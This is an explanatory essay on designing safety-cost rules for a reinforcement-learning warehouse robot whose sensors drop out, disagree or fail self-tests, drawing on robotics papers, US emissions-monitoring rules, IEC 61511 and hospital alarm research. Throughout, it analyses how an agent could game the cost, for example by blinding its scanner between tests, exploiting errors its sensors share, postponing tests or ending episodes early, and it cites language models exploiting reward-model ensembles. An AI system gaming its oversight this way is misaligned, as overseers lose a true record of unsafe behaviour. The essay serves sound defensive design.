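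Skand and colleagues tested the method on Cassie, a two-legged walking robot, by disabling four sensors that measure angles in its shins and ankles. Under an ordinary policy, Cassie fell when either shin sensor failed. Under the specially trained policy, it kept walking with all four disabled and covered 8 feet in 7.65 seconds, compared with 7.96 seconds under the ordinary policy with every sensor working. Each time is an average of only two trials. In simulated tasks with a robot arm, policies kept roughly 70% to 80% of their performance when only one camera remained. Cassie fell immediately when the researchers cut power to its motors in the middle of a squat, so shutting down after a sensor failure isn't safe for this robot either.

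The method assumes that the robot knows which sensors have failed and that the remaining ones provide enough information to act on. A policy that never used the unreliable sensor would not need to know when it had failed, but *VB-Com* (2025), a study of humanoid robots whose vision can fail, notes that ignoring the sensor would substantially limit performance.

Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues (2026), in *When Sensors Fail*, studied longer failures that can affect a whole group of sensors at once, as when several share a power line. They trained PPO on four simulated walking and running tasks, with settings that imply each sensor works about 61% of the time. All the policies lost reward when sensors failed. A Transformer, a network that can look back at a series of recent observations, had the highest median reward in all four tasks. A plain network without memory often did best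 when every sensor worked, but on average it had the largest drop in reward when sensors failed.

They also proved a limit on the average loss of reward, which is proportional to

Σ (share of time sensor i is down) × (average size of its reading)

The limit also grows with how sharply the policy's actions respond to its readings. The proof assumes that sensor failures are independent of the robot's situation. That assumption doesn't hold in a warehouse with one dusty aisle, because the robot's choice of route changes its failure rate. The experiments make the same assumption, so their agents had no opportunity to learn to avoid such places.

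### Why good control doesn't bring back the cost

Suppose this kind of training works perfectly, and the robot drives through aisle 9 as well without the missing readings as with them. It still loses six readings per trip, so the program can't check whether anyone was within two metres on those steps. Neither p nor u has changed, so the penalty is still λup and the robot still avoids the aisle.

This problem doesn't arise in the experiments because sensor failures hide information only from the policy, while the reward in Vogt-Lowell and colleagues' model always depends on the true state. A policy can also work with less information than measuring a cost requires. Cassie can stay upright using its remaining sensors because its joints are physically connected, but a robot can't detect a person standing in the dust from its wheel speeds.

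*Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) tested models that predict how the hot gas in a fusion reactor behaves. Sudden collapses of the gas, called disruptions, are a major hazard. When sensors dropped out at random, repeating the last valid reading almost completely solved the problem for models that process a sequence of readings. But when sensors failed just before a disruption, the error of one common type of model rose by 212%, and it raised none of the alarms it should have. The paper concludes that tests of robustness and tests of alarms can't replace each other. Similarly, if the warehouse robot repeated its last valid reading during a gap, it would miss anyone who walked up in that time.

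Better control reduces some of the harm from avoidance, because a robot that can finish a swerve without its scanner is safer if it has to swerve through dust. But better control also makes blocked sensors less of a handicap. In the earlier example with u = 0.3, each hidden step lost the robot 0.1 in deliveries, so it gained from hiding only when λ rose above 0.5. If robust training cut that loss to 0.02, the robot would gain from hiding at any λ above 0.1. A designer who trains a robot to work without its sensors therefore has less room to lower the fault charge.

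## What changes when sensors disagree or fail a self-test?

When sensors disagree or fail a self-test, the designer has more options than with a missing reading, and the agent has more ways to respond, because the program still has data to use. If the scanner returns no reading, the program has no distance. If the scanner and the camera disagree, it has two distances, and one of them may be right. After a failed self-test, it has a series of readings that look normal, but some may be false.

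### What to enter when readings conflict

The charging rule applies a flat charge of 1 whenever two readings differ by more than the tolerance. The program could instead use the shorter distance, which is the worse reading, or the designer could add a third sensor, such as a radar, and use the middle of the three distances.

For a cost that is either 0 or 1, the flat charge and the worse reading usually give the same number. If either distance is under two metres, both rules record a cost of 1. They differ only when the readings disagree but both show a safe distance, such as 6 and 9 metres. In the table, both rules use only the scanner and the camera.

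| Fault | True distance (m) | Scanner, camera, radar (m) | True cost | Flat charge | Worse of two | Middle of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner reads too near | 5 | 1.5, 5, 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Camera reads too far | 6 | 6, 9, 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Scanner and camera read too far, by different amounts | 1.5 | 4, 6, 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Scanner and camera read too far, by the same amount | 1.5 | 4, 4, 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

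Taking the worse of two readings never understates the cost as long as one of the sensors is right. Taking the middle of three readings requires two sensors to be right, but a single faulty sensor then uses up none of the budget. Charging a flat cost for disagreement also works when both sensors are wrong, unless they happen to agree.

Industrial protection systems use both alternatives to the flat charge. Siemens' *Wiring and Voting Architectures for failsafe Analog Input Modules* (2017) describes a plant that closes two valves if the pressure, temperature or filling level requires it. Either of two temperature sensors can close the valves (1oo2, for "one out of two"), while two of three pressure sensors must agree to close them (2oo3). Comparing the worse of two readings with a limit is equivalent to a 1oo2 vote, and comparing the middle of three is equivalent to a 2oo3 vote. Siemens recommends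 three sensors where the operator also wants the plant to keep running when one fails.

The rules also differ in how much they encourage the agent to keep its sensors working. Under the worse-of-two rule, a camera stuck at 9 metres never adds any cost, so the agent has no reason to avoid whatever broke it, and the record depends on the scanner alone. Under the middle-of-three rule, a sensor stuck at a long distance makes the middle value the longer of the other two readings, so one more fault can hide a person. The flat charge penalizes the first fault. A designer who chooses one of the other rules should at least have the program report each conflict to someone who can repair the sensor.

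### Agreement without accuracy

Suppose the designer moves the camera onto the robot, behind the same window as the scanner. A smear of dirt on the window hides a nearby person from both sensors, so both report the rack four metres away. Because the sensors agree, the program records no safety violation, as the last row of the table shows.

On an unsafe step, the agent loses λ if at least one of the two sensors is right, and nothing if both are wrong in the same way. Penalizing disagreement therefore removes the gain from misleading one sensor but not from misleading both, so the agent benefits when the sensors agree, whether or not they are accurate.

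Two sensors are wrong at the same time much more often when their faults share a cause. If each sensor wrongly shows a safe distance on 1% of steps and the faults are independent, both do so on 0.01% of steps, or one step every ten episodes. If a tenth of each sensor's faults have a shared cause, both are wrong on about 0.1% of steps, or one step per episode.

Language models provide some evidence that learners exploit shared errors. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) trained language models using groups of reward models, which are networks that predict how highly people would rate an answer. Combining several reward models made it harder for the language model to earn high scores by exploiting their mistakes, but did not eliminate the problem, because all the models in a group made similar errors. Groups whose members differed from the first stage of training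 generalised better than those whose members differed only in the last stage. By analogy, a camera and a radar in separate housings should share fewer errors than two scanners behind one window.

*Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision*, a 2020 paper on agents that learn from noisy rewards, suggests another check. Its method scores how well a policy fits each reward, then subtracts a multiple of the policy's fit to rewards drawn at random from other steps. A policy that fits any reward equally well therefore loses much of its score.

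A designer could adapt this by comparing the scanner's reading on one step with the camera's reading on another. On a moving robot, readings from healthy sensors should usually differ, whereas two sensors frozen at 4 metres would still agree. But the check would miss a smear that hides people and leaves the racks visible. To find such a smear, someone has to place an object at a known distance, which is the idea behind a self-test.

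### How wide a gap to allow

Healthy sensors also disagree slightly, so the tolerance determines how often the program counts ordinary measurement noise as a violation. Suppose each sensor has independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The difference between the two readings then has a standard deviation of √2 × 10, or about 14 cm. The last two columns of the table show how often the program would detect a fault that adds a constant error to one sensor.

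| Tolerance | Charges per 1,000 healthy steps | Steps flagged, 40 cm fault | Steps flagged, 60 cm fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 34 | 76% | 98% |
| 40 cm | 4.7 | 50% | 92% |
| 50 cm | 0.4 | 24% | 76% |

With a 30 cm tolerance, the program flags about 3.4% of healthy steps. These false alarms add 34 violations, which exceeds the budget of 25 even if the robot never goes near anyone, so no policy can comply and λ keeps rising. A 50 cm tolerance flags only about 0.04% of healthy steps, but it misses most readings with a 40 cm error and a quarter of those with a 60 cm error.

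A missed fault does less damage if the program always records the shorter of the two distances. If it records the average instead, a true distance of 1.8 metres and a false one of 2.3 become 2.05, and the program doesn't count the violation.

Averaging the gap over time works better than widening the tolerance. The average gap over four steps has a standard deviation of about 7 cm, so a 30 cm tolerance flags about 0.002% of healthy averages and 92% of those with a 40 cm fault. However, averaging delays detection by a few steps and assumes that errors on successive steps are independent. That assumption can fail, because a reflective jacket that confuses the scanner will probably do so for as long as its wearer is in view.

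The robot's movement also affects the gap between sensor readings. Suppose the camera's distance reading arrives a fifth of a second late and the robot approaches someone at one metre per second. Even without noise, the readings would then differ by 20 cm. With the usual noise, a 30 cm tolerance flags 24% of steps instead of 3.4%, so the agent learns to approach people slowly. That may be welcome in a warehouse, but the designer should correct the delay and decide separately how fast the robot may go.

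### Experiments with disagreeing models

No published experiment seems to assign a learner a safety cost because two instruments conflict. The nearest experiments penalize disagreement among neural networks. In disagreement-regularized imitation learning (DRIL), several networks learn to copy an expert from the same few demonstrations. They tend to agree in situations the expert demonstrated and disagree elsewhere. Another agent then receives a reward for staying in situations where they agree.

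In *Continuous Mean-Zero Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning (CMZ-DRIL)*, Ford, Gardner and colleagues (2024) first tried a reward that only subtracted points, in proportion to the disagreement. In CartPole, a simple task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, the agent quickly left the permitted area because this ended the episode and stopped the losses. A reward that is usually positive can instead encourage the agent to prolong an episode for no good reason.

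They solved this by subtracting a running average, so the agent lost points only when disagreement was above its recent average. In tests on two simulated robots, with one demonstration episode each, the average score rose from 708 with plain imitation to 1,690 on one robot, and from 704 to 1,140 on the other. The gains are large, but each comparison rests on five training runs.

A running average applied to sensors would gradually cancel the violation counted for a lasting fault. Each step gives 99% of the weight to the past, so the average absorbs 63% of a sudden, permanent disagreement within 100 steps and 95% within 300. By the middle of a 1,000-step episode, a permanently broken camera would add almost nothing to the robot's violation count.

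In *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*, Petrazzini and Antonelo (2026) applied a fixed threshold to the disagreement among five networks in a car-racing game. The agent received a reward of −1 when disagreement exceeded the 98th percentile of its level on the expert's own data, and 1 otherwise. The threshold is similar to a tolerance between two sensors, and because it is set at that percentile, it flags about 2% of the expert's steps. For one type of learner, disagreement seldom crossed the threshold, so nearly every step received a reward of 1 and the reward contained little information about how to drive.

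With a single demonstration, the method beat the best plain imitation by 61% or 112%, depending on which expert gave the demonstration. However, the researchers used the true game score to pick the versions of the agent behind these figures, and a designer whose safety cost is unreliable has no equivalent measure to use.

Their measure of disagreement also depends on the size of the agent's action. An agent that barely moves the controls has almost no measured disagreement, however much the five networks differ. Further training to imitate the expert should limit this, but a warehouse learner that only had to keep down its charges for safety violations would not have that correction.

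Disagreement among networks usually comes from a lack of data. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, made the cost of a possible collision depend on how uncertain the model was. Their drone and toy car moved cautiously in unfamiliar places and sped up as the model's uncertainty fell. More driving does not fix a miscalibrated camera, so a penalty for conflicting sensors would not fade in the same way.

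*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (2018) gradually increases its penalty on uncertain actions, because a strong penalty at the start would discourage the exploration that reduces uncertainty. Exploration does not resolve a conflict between sensors, so this reason for starting with a low penalty does not apply to sensor conflicts.

### How far back a failed test reaches

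The robot's scanner tests itself every 100 steps. After a failed test, each step counts as a safety violation until the scanner passes a later test. If the scanner passes at step 400 and fails at step 500, the designer must also decide whether to count the steps in between as violations.

If the program counts steps as violations only from the failed test onwards, earlier false readings stay in the record. Suppose the robot can dirty its scanner just after a passed test, take 30 unsafe steps, and clean the scanner as soon as the next test fails. Its recorded cost is 1 instead of 30. If the program also counts every step since the last pass, the cost is 100, so dirtying the scanner no longer lowers it. This also restores the guarantee that the recorded cost is never below the true cost, as long as the test catches every fault that lasts until it runs.

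The drawback is that a single innocent failure counts as many violations, enough to use up four episodes' worth of budget. If innocent failures occur once in ten episodes, they add an average of about 10 violations per episode, compared with 0.1 if the program counts only the failed step.

Failed tests would also be spread unevenly across batches. About 4% of 30-episode batches would have none, and about 7% would have six or more, which would add at least 20 violations per episode. λ would therefore jump up and down for reasons unrelated to the current policy. Counting 50 violations per failed test instead of 100 would match the average number of bad readings if faults were equally likely to begin at any step, but 50 would be too low if the agent broke its scanner right after each passed test.

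The learner must also connect the violations to their cause, which may lie up to 100 steps back. If the program records all 100 violations at the failed test, every earlier action in the episode is followed by the same 100 violations, including actions unrelated to the fault. If it instead goes back and records one violation for each step since the last pass, the action just after that pass is followed by 100 violations and an action at step 440 by only 60. The agent then gets the strongest signal against the earliest actions, even if the robot dirtied its scanner at step 440. Either way, it takes many episodes to show that only the action that dirtied the scanner makes a failed test more likely. Testing every 10 steps would shorten the search for the cause and reduce the violations for one failure to 10.

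Fixed test times create another loophole. If the robot can wipe its scanner just before each test, it passes every time and neither rule charges it. Random tests make this harder. Suppose the program has a 1% chance of testing on each step, and the agent blinds its scanner for 30 steps that are all unsafe. The chance of a test during those steps is 26%. If one occurs, the program charges for all 30 blinded steps plus an average of 99 steps since the last pass. The expected charge is 0.26 × 129, or about 34, which is slightly more than the 30 violations the agent would hide. By the same calculation, hiding gains the agent nothing over a stretch of any length, provided that the earlier steps were safe and that charges can reach back into the previous episode.

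### How US power plants handle failed tests

Part 75, the federal rule that makes power plants enter substitute values for missing readings, also covers monitors that fail their tests. J. J. Keller's *Appendix B to Part 75* (2023) requires plants to check their pollution monitors every day against gases of known concentration. A sulphur dioxide monitor generally fails if its error exceeds 5% of the top of its measuring range. Its data are then invalid until it passes another test, and the plant must enter substitute values for those hours, as eCFR's *§ 75.30 General provisions* explains.

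A failed test normally does not invalidate earlier readings. If a monitor passes at 8 a.m. on Monday, starts to drift at noon and fails at 8 a.m. on Tuesday, the 20 hours of drifting data still count as valid. If the plant repairs the monitor and it passes a new test within the same hour as the failure, the plant may not have to substitute any data.

With daily tests, this leaves at most about a day of bad data. The relative accuracy test audit, which compares the monitor with a separate reference measurement, takes place only every six or twelve months. If a monitor fails the audit, its data are invalid from that hour onwards, but months of earlier readings still stand. The daily tests may have caught some kinds of fault in the meantime.

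Part 75 does invalidate earlier readings in a few cases. After certain repairs, for example, a plant may treat its readings as conditionally valid once the monitor has passed a quick initial test. If the monitor then fails the full test, those readings can become invalid retroactively. A quarterly check on gas-flow monitors can also invalidate readings retroactively, but only back to the start of the quarter after the one with the suspicious data.

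A separate US rule for gas monitors, *Appendix F to Part 60* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), more readily invalidates data recorded before a failed check. If a daily check finds drift of more than four times the specification, the data are invalid from the previous day's check onward. Smaller drift that is still more than twice the specification invalidates data only if it occurs on five consecutive days, and only from the fifth day's check.

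But Part 60 excludes invalid data from the compliance calculation, while Part 75 replaces them, often with high values. Exclusion has the same weakness as ignoring missing readings, though minimum data requirements limit how much a plant can leave out. Neither rule combines a general reach-back with a worst-case value, as the strict charge for the robot does.

### Postponed tests

If a failed test counts as a safety violation and a skipped test doesn't, an agent that can choose when to test will learn to delay testing. Suppose the robot has to drive to a marked target to test its scanner. Even when the scanner is clean, the trip takes time and the test might fail, so the agent does best by never going.

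Part 75 closes most of this loophole by making each pass expire. A passed daily test validates a monitor's data for 26 hours, which allows two hours of delay. After that, the data are invalid from the next hour until the monitor passes a new test, as they would be after a failure. The less frequent tests have longer grace periods of 168 operating hours for a quarterly check at several gas concentrations and 720 for the accuracy audit. A plant that expects to fail its audit could therefore put it off by up to 30 days of continuous running.

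The rule also covers a plant that stops a periodic test that seems to be going badly. The test counts as failed if the plant stopped it because of a problem with the monitor, but not if the reason was unrelated, such as a forced shutdown of the generating unit.

EPA's *Frequent Questions About Quality-Assurance Requirements During the COVID-19 National Emergency* says that in normal times these provisions create a strong incentive to test regularly, though this is the agency's judgement and not a measured effect. In 2020 the agency made a temporary exception for plants whose testers could not travel or enter the site. These plants could keep reporting measured data that were otherwise valid, but they had to notify the agency of each delayed test, explain the reason and test as soon as practicable.

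For the robot, an expiry date alone is not enough if a failed test also makes earlier steps count as violations. A failed test at step 100 would add 100 violations for past steps, while a skipped test would add violations only from step 101, so the agent would still do better to skip it. To remove this advantage, the program can count every step since the last pass as a violation once the test is overdue, and remove those violations if the scanner passes a late test. A failed test then adds no more violations than a skipped one, and a passed test adds fewer, so the agent has a reason to test. The program should also run a test at the end of each episode, because otherwise up to 99 steps would go unchecked.

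Cancelling the counted violations is safe only if a scanner that passes its test now was also working earlier. A robot that can clean its scanner on the way to the target could remove the evidence of an earlier fault, so wherever possible the designer should not let the robot choose when tests run.

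## How often are the charges false alarms, and who bears them?

A fault charge is false if the step was actually safe, even if the fault was real. If dust blocks the warehouse robot's scanner while nobody is nearby, the program detects a real fault but counts a violation that didn't happen. Even perfect fault detection would therefore leave false charges. Their number depends on how often people are nearby when a reading fails.

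### Why most charges fall on safe steps

If a person is within two metres during one in ten sensor dropouts, 90% of the charges for dropouts are false alarms, even though the sensor did fail each time.

One in ten is already a high figure for this robot. At its budget of 25 violations it is too close to someone on only 2.5% of steps, so if dropouts have nothing to do with people, 97.5% of the charges are false. To reach one in ten, the scanner has to fail more readily when someone is close. Let r be the share of steps that are unsafe, and let k be how many times likelier a dropout is on an unsafe step than on a safe one. The share of false charges is then

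(1 − r) / (1 − r + kr)

| How much likelier a dropout is on an unsafe step (k) | False charges if 2.5% of steps are unsafe | False charges if 0.5% of steps are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| 4.3 times | 90% | 98% |
| 39 times | 50% | 84% |

This is the base-rate effect, familiar from medical tests for rare diseases. When danger is rare, most warnings are false unless the warning is very strongly correlated with the danger. The last column describes a robot that has learned to keep away from people. Its scanner is no worse than before, but a larger share of its charges are false. A designer who judged the rule by the share of charges that were correct would therefore rate it lower as the robot got safer.

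A false charge can still be useful. If the robot parks with its scanner blocked and nobody is near, the charge still discourages it from blocking the scanner next time. A false charge for radio noise that the robot can't influence doesn't have this benefit. The percentage of false charges doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

A designer can estimate the percentage of charges that are false by checking a random sample of charged steps against an independent camera. If 90 of 100 sampled steps were safe, the 95% confidence interval for that percentage is about 82% to 95%. The sample should cover many separate outages, because steps within one outage tend to be alike.

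### How engineers count spurious trips

In industrial protection systems, the counterpart of a false charge is a spurious trip, a shutdown when there is no danger. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) shows how to calculate the rate of spurious trips from the failure rates of the parts.

Two kinds of sensor failure matter. A safe failure pushes the system towards a shutdown, as when a wire breaks in a circuit that needs current to keep the plant running. A dangerous failure stops the system from acting when it should, as when a sensor sticks at a normal value. Diagnostics reveal some of the dangerous failures, and the plant can be set up to trip on those as well. The spurious-trip rate f of one sensor is therefore

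f = rate of safe failures

or, if detected faults also trip the system,

f = rate of safe failures + rate of detected dangerous failures

The second setting is the industrial practice most similar to the charging rule. A hypothetical sensor with 1 safe failure and 4 detected dangerous failures per million hours would cause 1 spurious trip per million hours under the first setting and 5 under the second.

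Ye then gives formulas for groups of identical sensors, using the M-out-of-N notation from the section on conflicting sensors. Here β is the share of failures in which a common cause affects all the sensors at once, and T is the average repair time.

1oo1: f

1oo2: 2f

2oo3: 6(1 − β)²f²T + βf

With 1oo2, either sensor can trip the plant on its own, so the false-trip rate doubles. With 2oo3, two sensors must be in a failed state at the same time. Any of the three can fail first, at a combined rate of 3f, and one of the other two then fails during the repair with a probability of about 2fT. Multiplying these gives 6f²T. The factor (1 − β)² removes common-cause failures from this term, and βf adds them back separately because a common cause can make several sensors fail at once.

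The table shows this calculation for the invented sensor, with f = 5 per million hours, β = 5% and T = 72 hours. It includes 1oo3, for which Ye's formula is 3f.

| Arrangement | Spurious trips per year | About one trip every |
|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 0.044 | 23 years |
| 1oo2 | 0.088 | 11 years |
| 1oo3 | 0.131 | 8 years |
| 2oo3 | 0.002 | 440 years |

If any fault counts as a violation, each new sensor adds its own failures to the total. Voting lowers the rate by ignoring a lone failure, but it doesn't filter out common-cause failures, which affect several sensors at once. These account for 96% of the remaining trips in the 2oo3 row. Repairing sensors twice as fast would lower the 2oo3 trip rate by about 2%, whereas halving the share of sensor failures that have a common cause would nearly halve it.

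Ignoring common-cause failures makes voting look far better at avoiding spurious trips than it is. *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS*, a guide from the safety consultancy Kenexis, lists trip rates of 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ for one sensor and 8.7 × 10⁻⁹ for two-out-of-three (2oo3) voting. These match Ye's formulas with a 72-hour repair time and a common-cause share (β) of zero. If the rates are hourly, 2oo3 would trip spuriously about once in 13,000 years. With a common-cause share of 5%, it would do so about once in 490 years.

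The guide also puts the chance that the sensors fail to respond to real danger at 3.3% for one sensor, 0.14% for 1oo2 and 0.43% for 2oo3. The two lower figures also seem to omit failures with a common cause, so they are probably too low, but the ranking is typical. A plant that moves from 1oo2 to 2oo3 gets somewhat weaker protection but many fewer false shutdowns.

Robot sensors drop out far more often than plant sensors break. Suppose each sensor on a robot loses 1% of its readings, independently of the others. If the program charges whenever any reading is missing, it makes about 10 charges per episode with one sensor, 20 with two and 30 with three. With three sensors, the charges exceed the budget of 25 even if the robot meets nobody.

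If the program instead charges only when at least two of the three readings are missing, the number falls to about 0.3 per episode. If 5% of each sensor's dropouts have a common cause, such as a loose power connector, the number rises to about 0.8, and the common cause accounts for nearly two thirds of that. When only one reading is missing, the program can record the worse of the other two, but the robot can then lose one sensor without being charged for it.

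### Time to repair

IEC 61511, the international standard for protection systems in the process industry, gives plants a way to handle a single broken sensor without ignoring it or shutting down at once. The first edition (IEC, 2003) sets out what must happen when a plant detects a dangerous fault.

| Faulty part | Permitted response |
|---|---|
| One that has a backup | Move to a safe state, or keep operating safely during a repair within the assumed repair time |
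| One without a backup, needed only when a hazard arises | Move to a safe state, or repair it within the assumed time while other measures reduce the risk by at least as much |
| One without a backup, needed continuously | Move to a safe state before the hazardous event could occur |

In the first two cases too, the plant has to move to a safe state if a repair exceeds its time limit. The limit comes from the plant's reliability calculation, which uses an assumed average repair time. A longer repair leaves the plant with less protection than calculated.

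The 2016 second edition reworded the clause, which Kenexis calls "dramatically shorter". Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates* reports that a plant now needs compensating measures whenever a safety function is out of service while hazards are present. Ed Marszal, president of Kenexis and a longtime member of the US committee on the standard, describes much the same basic choice as before. The plant either raises an alarm and repairs the part in time, with other measures in place, or counts the fault as a vote to trip. He says almost everyone assumes 72 hours for a repair, though an offshore platform may need longer.

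Marszal also describes a response between those two. Some refineries add pure oxygen to the air in a reactor that burns hydrogen sulphide, to process more of it. Too much oxygen can set the catalyst on fire, so a temperature sensor triggers a shutdown if the reactor gets too hot. If that sensor fails, shutting down the reactor might stop the whole refinery, but continuing to add oxygen would be dangerous. The operators can close off only the oxygen and run on air until someone has repaired the sensor, which reduces output but removes the worst hazard.

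A designer could build a similar allowance into the charging rule. With a scanner and a camera, the program might charge nothing for the first 20 steps after one of them drops out, as long as the other still works, and 1 per step after that. Two five-step camera dropouts would then add nothing instead of 10. A camera that broke at step 500 and stayed broken would still add 480 charges, so the agent would have nearly as much reason as before to avoid breaking it.

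During those 20 steps, the bound on true cost depends on one sensor. If the agent can also make that sensor give a false reading, nothing will contradict the reading during that time. The designer would also need to cap the number of uncharged steps per episode, as with the earlier low rate for short gaps.

The standard offers much less relief for a robot with a single scanner. A robot driving among people needs its distance reading all the time, so it is closest to the last row of the table, where the plant gets no repair period. The designer can still waive the charge when the aisle is closed to people, as in the earlier gate example. In a busy aisle, the standard supports treating the loss of the only scanner as unsafe as soon as it happens. Allowing time for repair therefore removes false charges mainly where the designer has already installed a second instrument or some other protection.

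### What the learner loses

False charges use up budget, as the earlier fault-charge calculations showed. They also make the recorded cost noisier, so the learner needs more episodes to tell which behaviour is safer.

Suppose two routes differ by an average of 2 unsafe steps per episode, and the count on each has a standard deviation of 5 across episodes. Estimating the difference with a standard error of 1, half its true size, takes 50 episodes on each route. The table shows what happens when false charges add an average of 10 per episode to each route's count.

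| False charges, averaging 10 per episode | Standard deviation of recorded cost | Episodes needed per route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 50 |
| Scattered one-step dropouts | 5.9 | 70 |
| A 50-step outage in one episode out of five | 20.6 | 850 |

Scattered dropouts do little harm here because every episode has a similar number of them. Long outages add the same number of charges on average but multiply the training needed by 17. The learner would still reach the right answer eventually, because the outages don't favour either route. A real learning algorithm adjusts its policy using the same recorded costs, though it doesn't compare two fixed routes, and the multiplier λ responds to the average cost in each batch.

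The designer can reduce this noise without lowering the charge on suspicious gaps. For example, if the warehouse's wireless network logs its failures, the program could leave out charges for outages caused by logged failures, provided people are no more likely to be near the robot during those outages than at other times. Giving the learner's cost predictor each sensor's status should also help, because it could then predict the remaining charges once an outage begins.

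### What false alarms do to people

In a plant, people bear the consequences of false alarms. According to Ye, frequent spurious trips cause lost production and create a chance of human error at every restart. Operators may also stop trusting the protection system and bypass it, temporarily or permanently, which can leave the plant with no protection.

Generowicz (2016), in *Functional safety*, writes that bypasses and overrides have contributed to many disasters. For one high level of protection, the first edition of the standard he describes generally required three shut-off valves in a row. The third valve raised the risk of spurious trips, and most plants fitted only two despite the rule. Cost and practicality also discouraged the third valve, so false alarms alone can't explain why plants broke the rule. The second edition allows two valves but requires better evidence of their reliability.

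Hospitals have more detailed records. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* counted 6,571 alarms from patient monitors, or 11.7 per patient. It is the closest parallel to sensor dropout, because 71.5% of the alarms concerned the technical state of the monitor and 28.5% the state of the patient. Detached leads and oxygen probes caused 2,892 alarms, 44% of the total. These alarms lasted 33 seconds on average for leads and 43 seconds for probes. Staff acknowledged or silenced an alarm 1,234 times, equal to 18.8% of the total. They didn't necessarily ignore the rest, because reattaching a lead also ends the alarm.

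*Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* cites research in which fewer than 23% of intensive care alarms called for any action. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites false-alarm rates of 86% to 99.5% for patient monitors. These figures measure different things, since an accurate alarm may still need no action.

Reviews of this research generally link frequent alarms to weaker responses. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* reviewed 32 publications. Their definitions varied, but most described alarm fatigue as a gradual loss of responsiveness after frequent or needless alarms. *Exploring ICU nurses’ response to alarm management* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed qualitative studies and concluded that frequent alarms in intensive care reduce nurses' trust in the alarm system and add to their workload.

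*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* directly measured how intensive-care nurses responded to alarms. It counted a response as effective if the nurse checked the alarm, interpreted the signs and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor. Nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual on managing alarms, and to 46.9% afterwards. In the other cases, they silenced the alarm, responded late, ignored it or switched it off without looking for the cause. These figures don't measure how many of the ineffective responses were due to false alarms. Heavy workloads could have the same effect, and the improvement followed the introduction of the manual.

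Experiments that vary the false-alarm rate on purpose have less consistent results. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* tested sound warnings of road hazards. When the warnings included false alarms, participants ignored them whether their overall reliability was high or low. The paper cites driving-simulator studies in which more false alarms made drivers less likely to comply with a warning, and others in which compliance stayed about the same. In one of the cited studies, false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system suffered less when it missed a real hazard. There is good evidence that people respond less to an alarm that is often false, but the research doesn't give a false-alarm rate at which they stop responding.

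Many of the needless alarms are short. In a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* recorded 565,413 alarms from devices that measure blood oxygen and pulse, and 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. A monitor that waited 30 seconds before sounding would have silenced most of them, but it would also have delayed the alarm for every real emergency by 30 seconds. A grace period before the robot's fault charge works similarly, except that delaying a charge in a training record doesn't delay help for anyone.

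### A learner that can't switch off the charge

The agent doesn't develop alarm fatigue. A nurse may take the hundredth false alarm less seriously than the first, but at a given λ the training program subtracts the same λu for every charge. A higher false-alarm rate may even have the opposite effect on the agent, because extra false charges can raise λ and so increase the amount subtracted for every later charge.

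Restart errors don't carry over either, since a charge doesn't stop the robot. The base-rate problem does carry over, and in one respect the learner is worse off than a nurse, who can look at the patient and see that a lead has come off. The learner receives the same charge whether or not anyone was near the robot.

Unlike the agent, the people training it can change or remove the rule. If dropouts keep pushing a robot over its budget, an engineer can lower the fault charge, widen the tolerance for disagreement, raise the budget or switch the rule off. Any of these changes might be sensible, but it might also remove the agent's reason to keep its sensors working. Experience in industrial plants suggests that a high rate of false charges makes such changes more likely, though that evidence comes from plant operators, not people who train robots.

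The standard's rules for bypasses would suit these changes well. The 2003 edition requires locks or passwords on bypass switches and an alarm or procedure that alerts the operator to any bypass. According to Generowicz, the 2016 edition adds that someone must authorise and log every bypass, and that the plant must have spare parts available to keep the bypass short. Kenexis advises basing the maximum length of a bypass on the repair or test time in the reliability calculation. A designer who suspends the charge for a broken camera could record who decided this and why, set a date for the charge to resume and, until then, keep people out of the aisles the camera covers.

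## When do worst-case charges make an agent overcautious or reckless?

Worst-case charges make an agent overcautious when those for unavoidable faults alone exceed the safety budget, and reckless when ending the episode incurs a smaller total charge than continuing without a sensor. A rising multiplier λ makes both problems worse because the reward then has less influence on the agent's behaviour.

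### A budget that no full episode can meet

Suppose the warehouse robot's scanner is worn and drops out on 3% of steps, whatever the robot does. Over 1,000 steps, the dropouts add 30 charges on average, which exceeds the budget of 25 even if nobody enters the warehouse, so no policy that completes the episode can comply. With u = 1, the same happens at any fault rate above 2.5%.

Theoretical work usually relies on an assumption that rules out this problem. *CSPO* (2026), a training method with a multiplier, assumes that at least one policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare. If no policy can satisfy the constraint, no value of λ is high enough to enforce it. In the robot example, the average episode cost can't fall below 30, so λ rises after every batch. The table shows the robot's training with α = 0.01, assuming for now that it can't end an episode early.

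| What the robot does | Recorded unsafe steps | Fault charges | Total | Change in λ per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers as usual | 20 | 30 | 50 | +0.25 |
| Keeps more distance from people | 5 | 30 | 35 | +0.10 |
| Never goes near anyone | 0 | 30 | 30 | +0.05 |

The last row then repeats for as long as training continues, and λ rises by another 50 every 1,000 batches.

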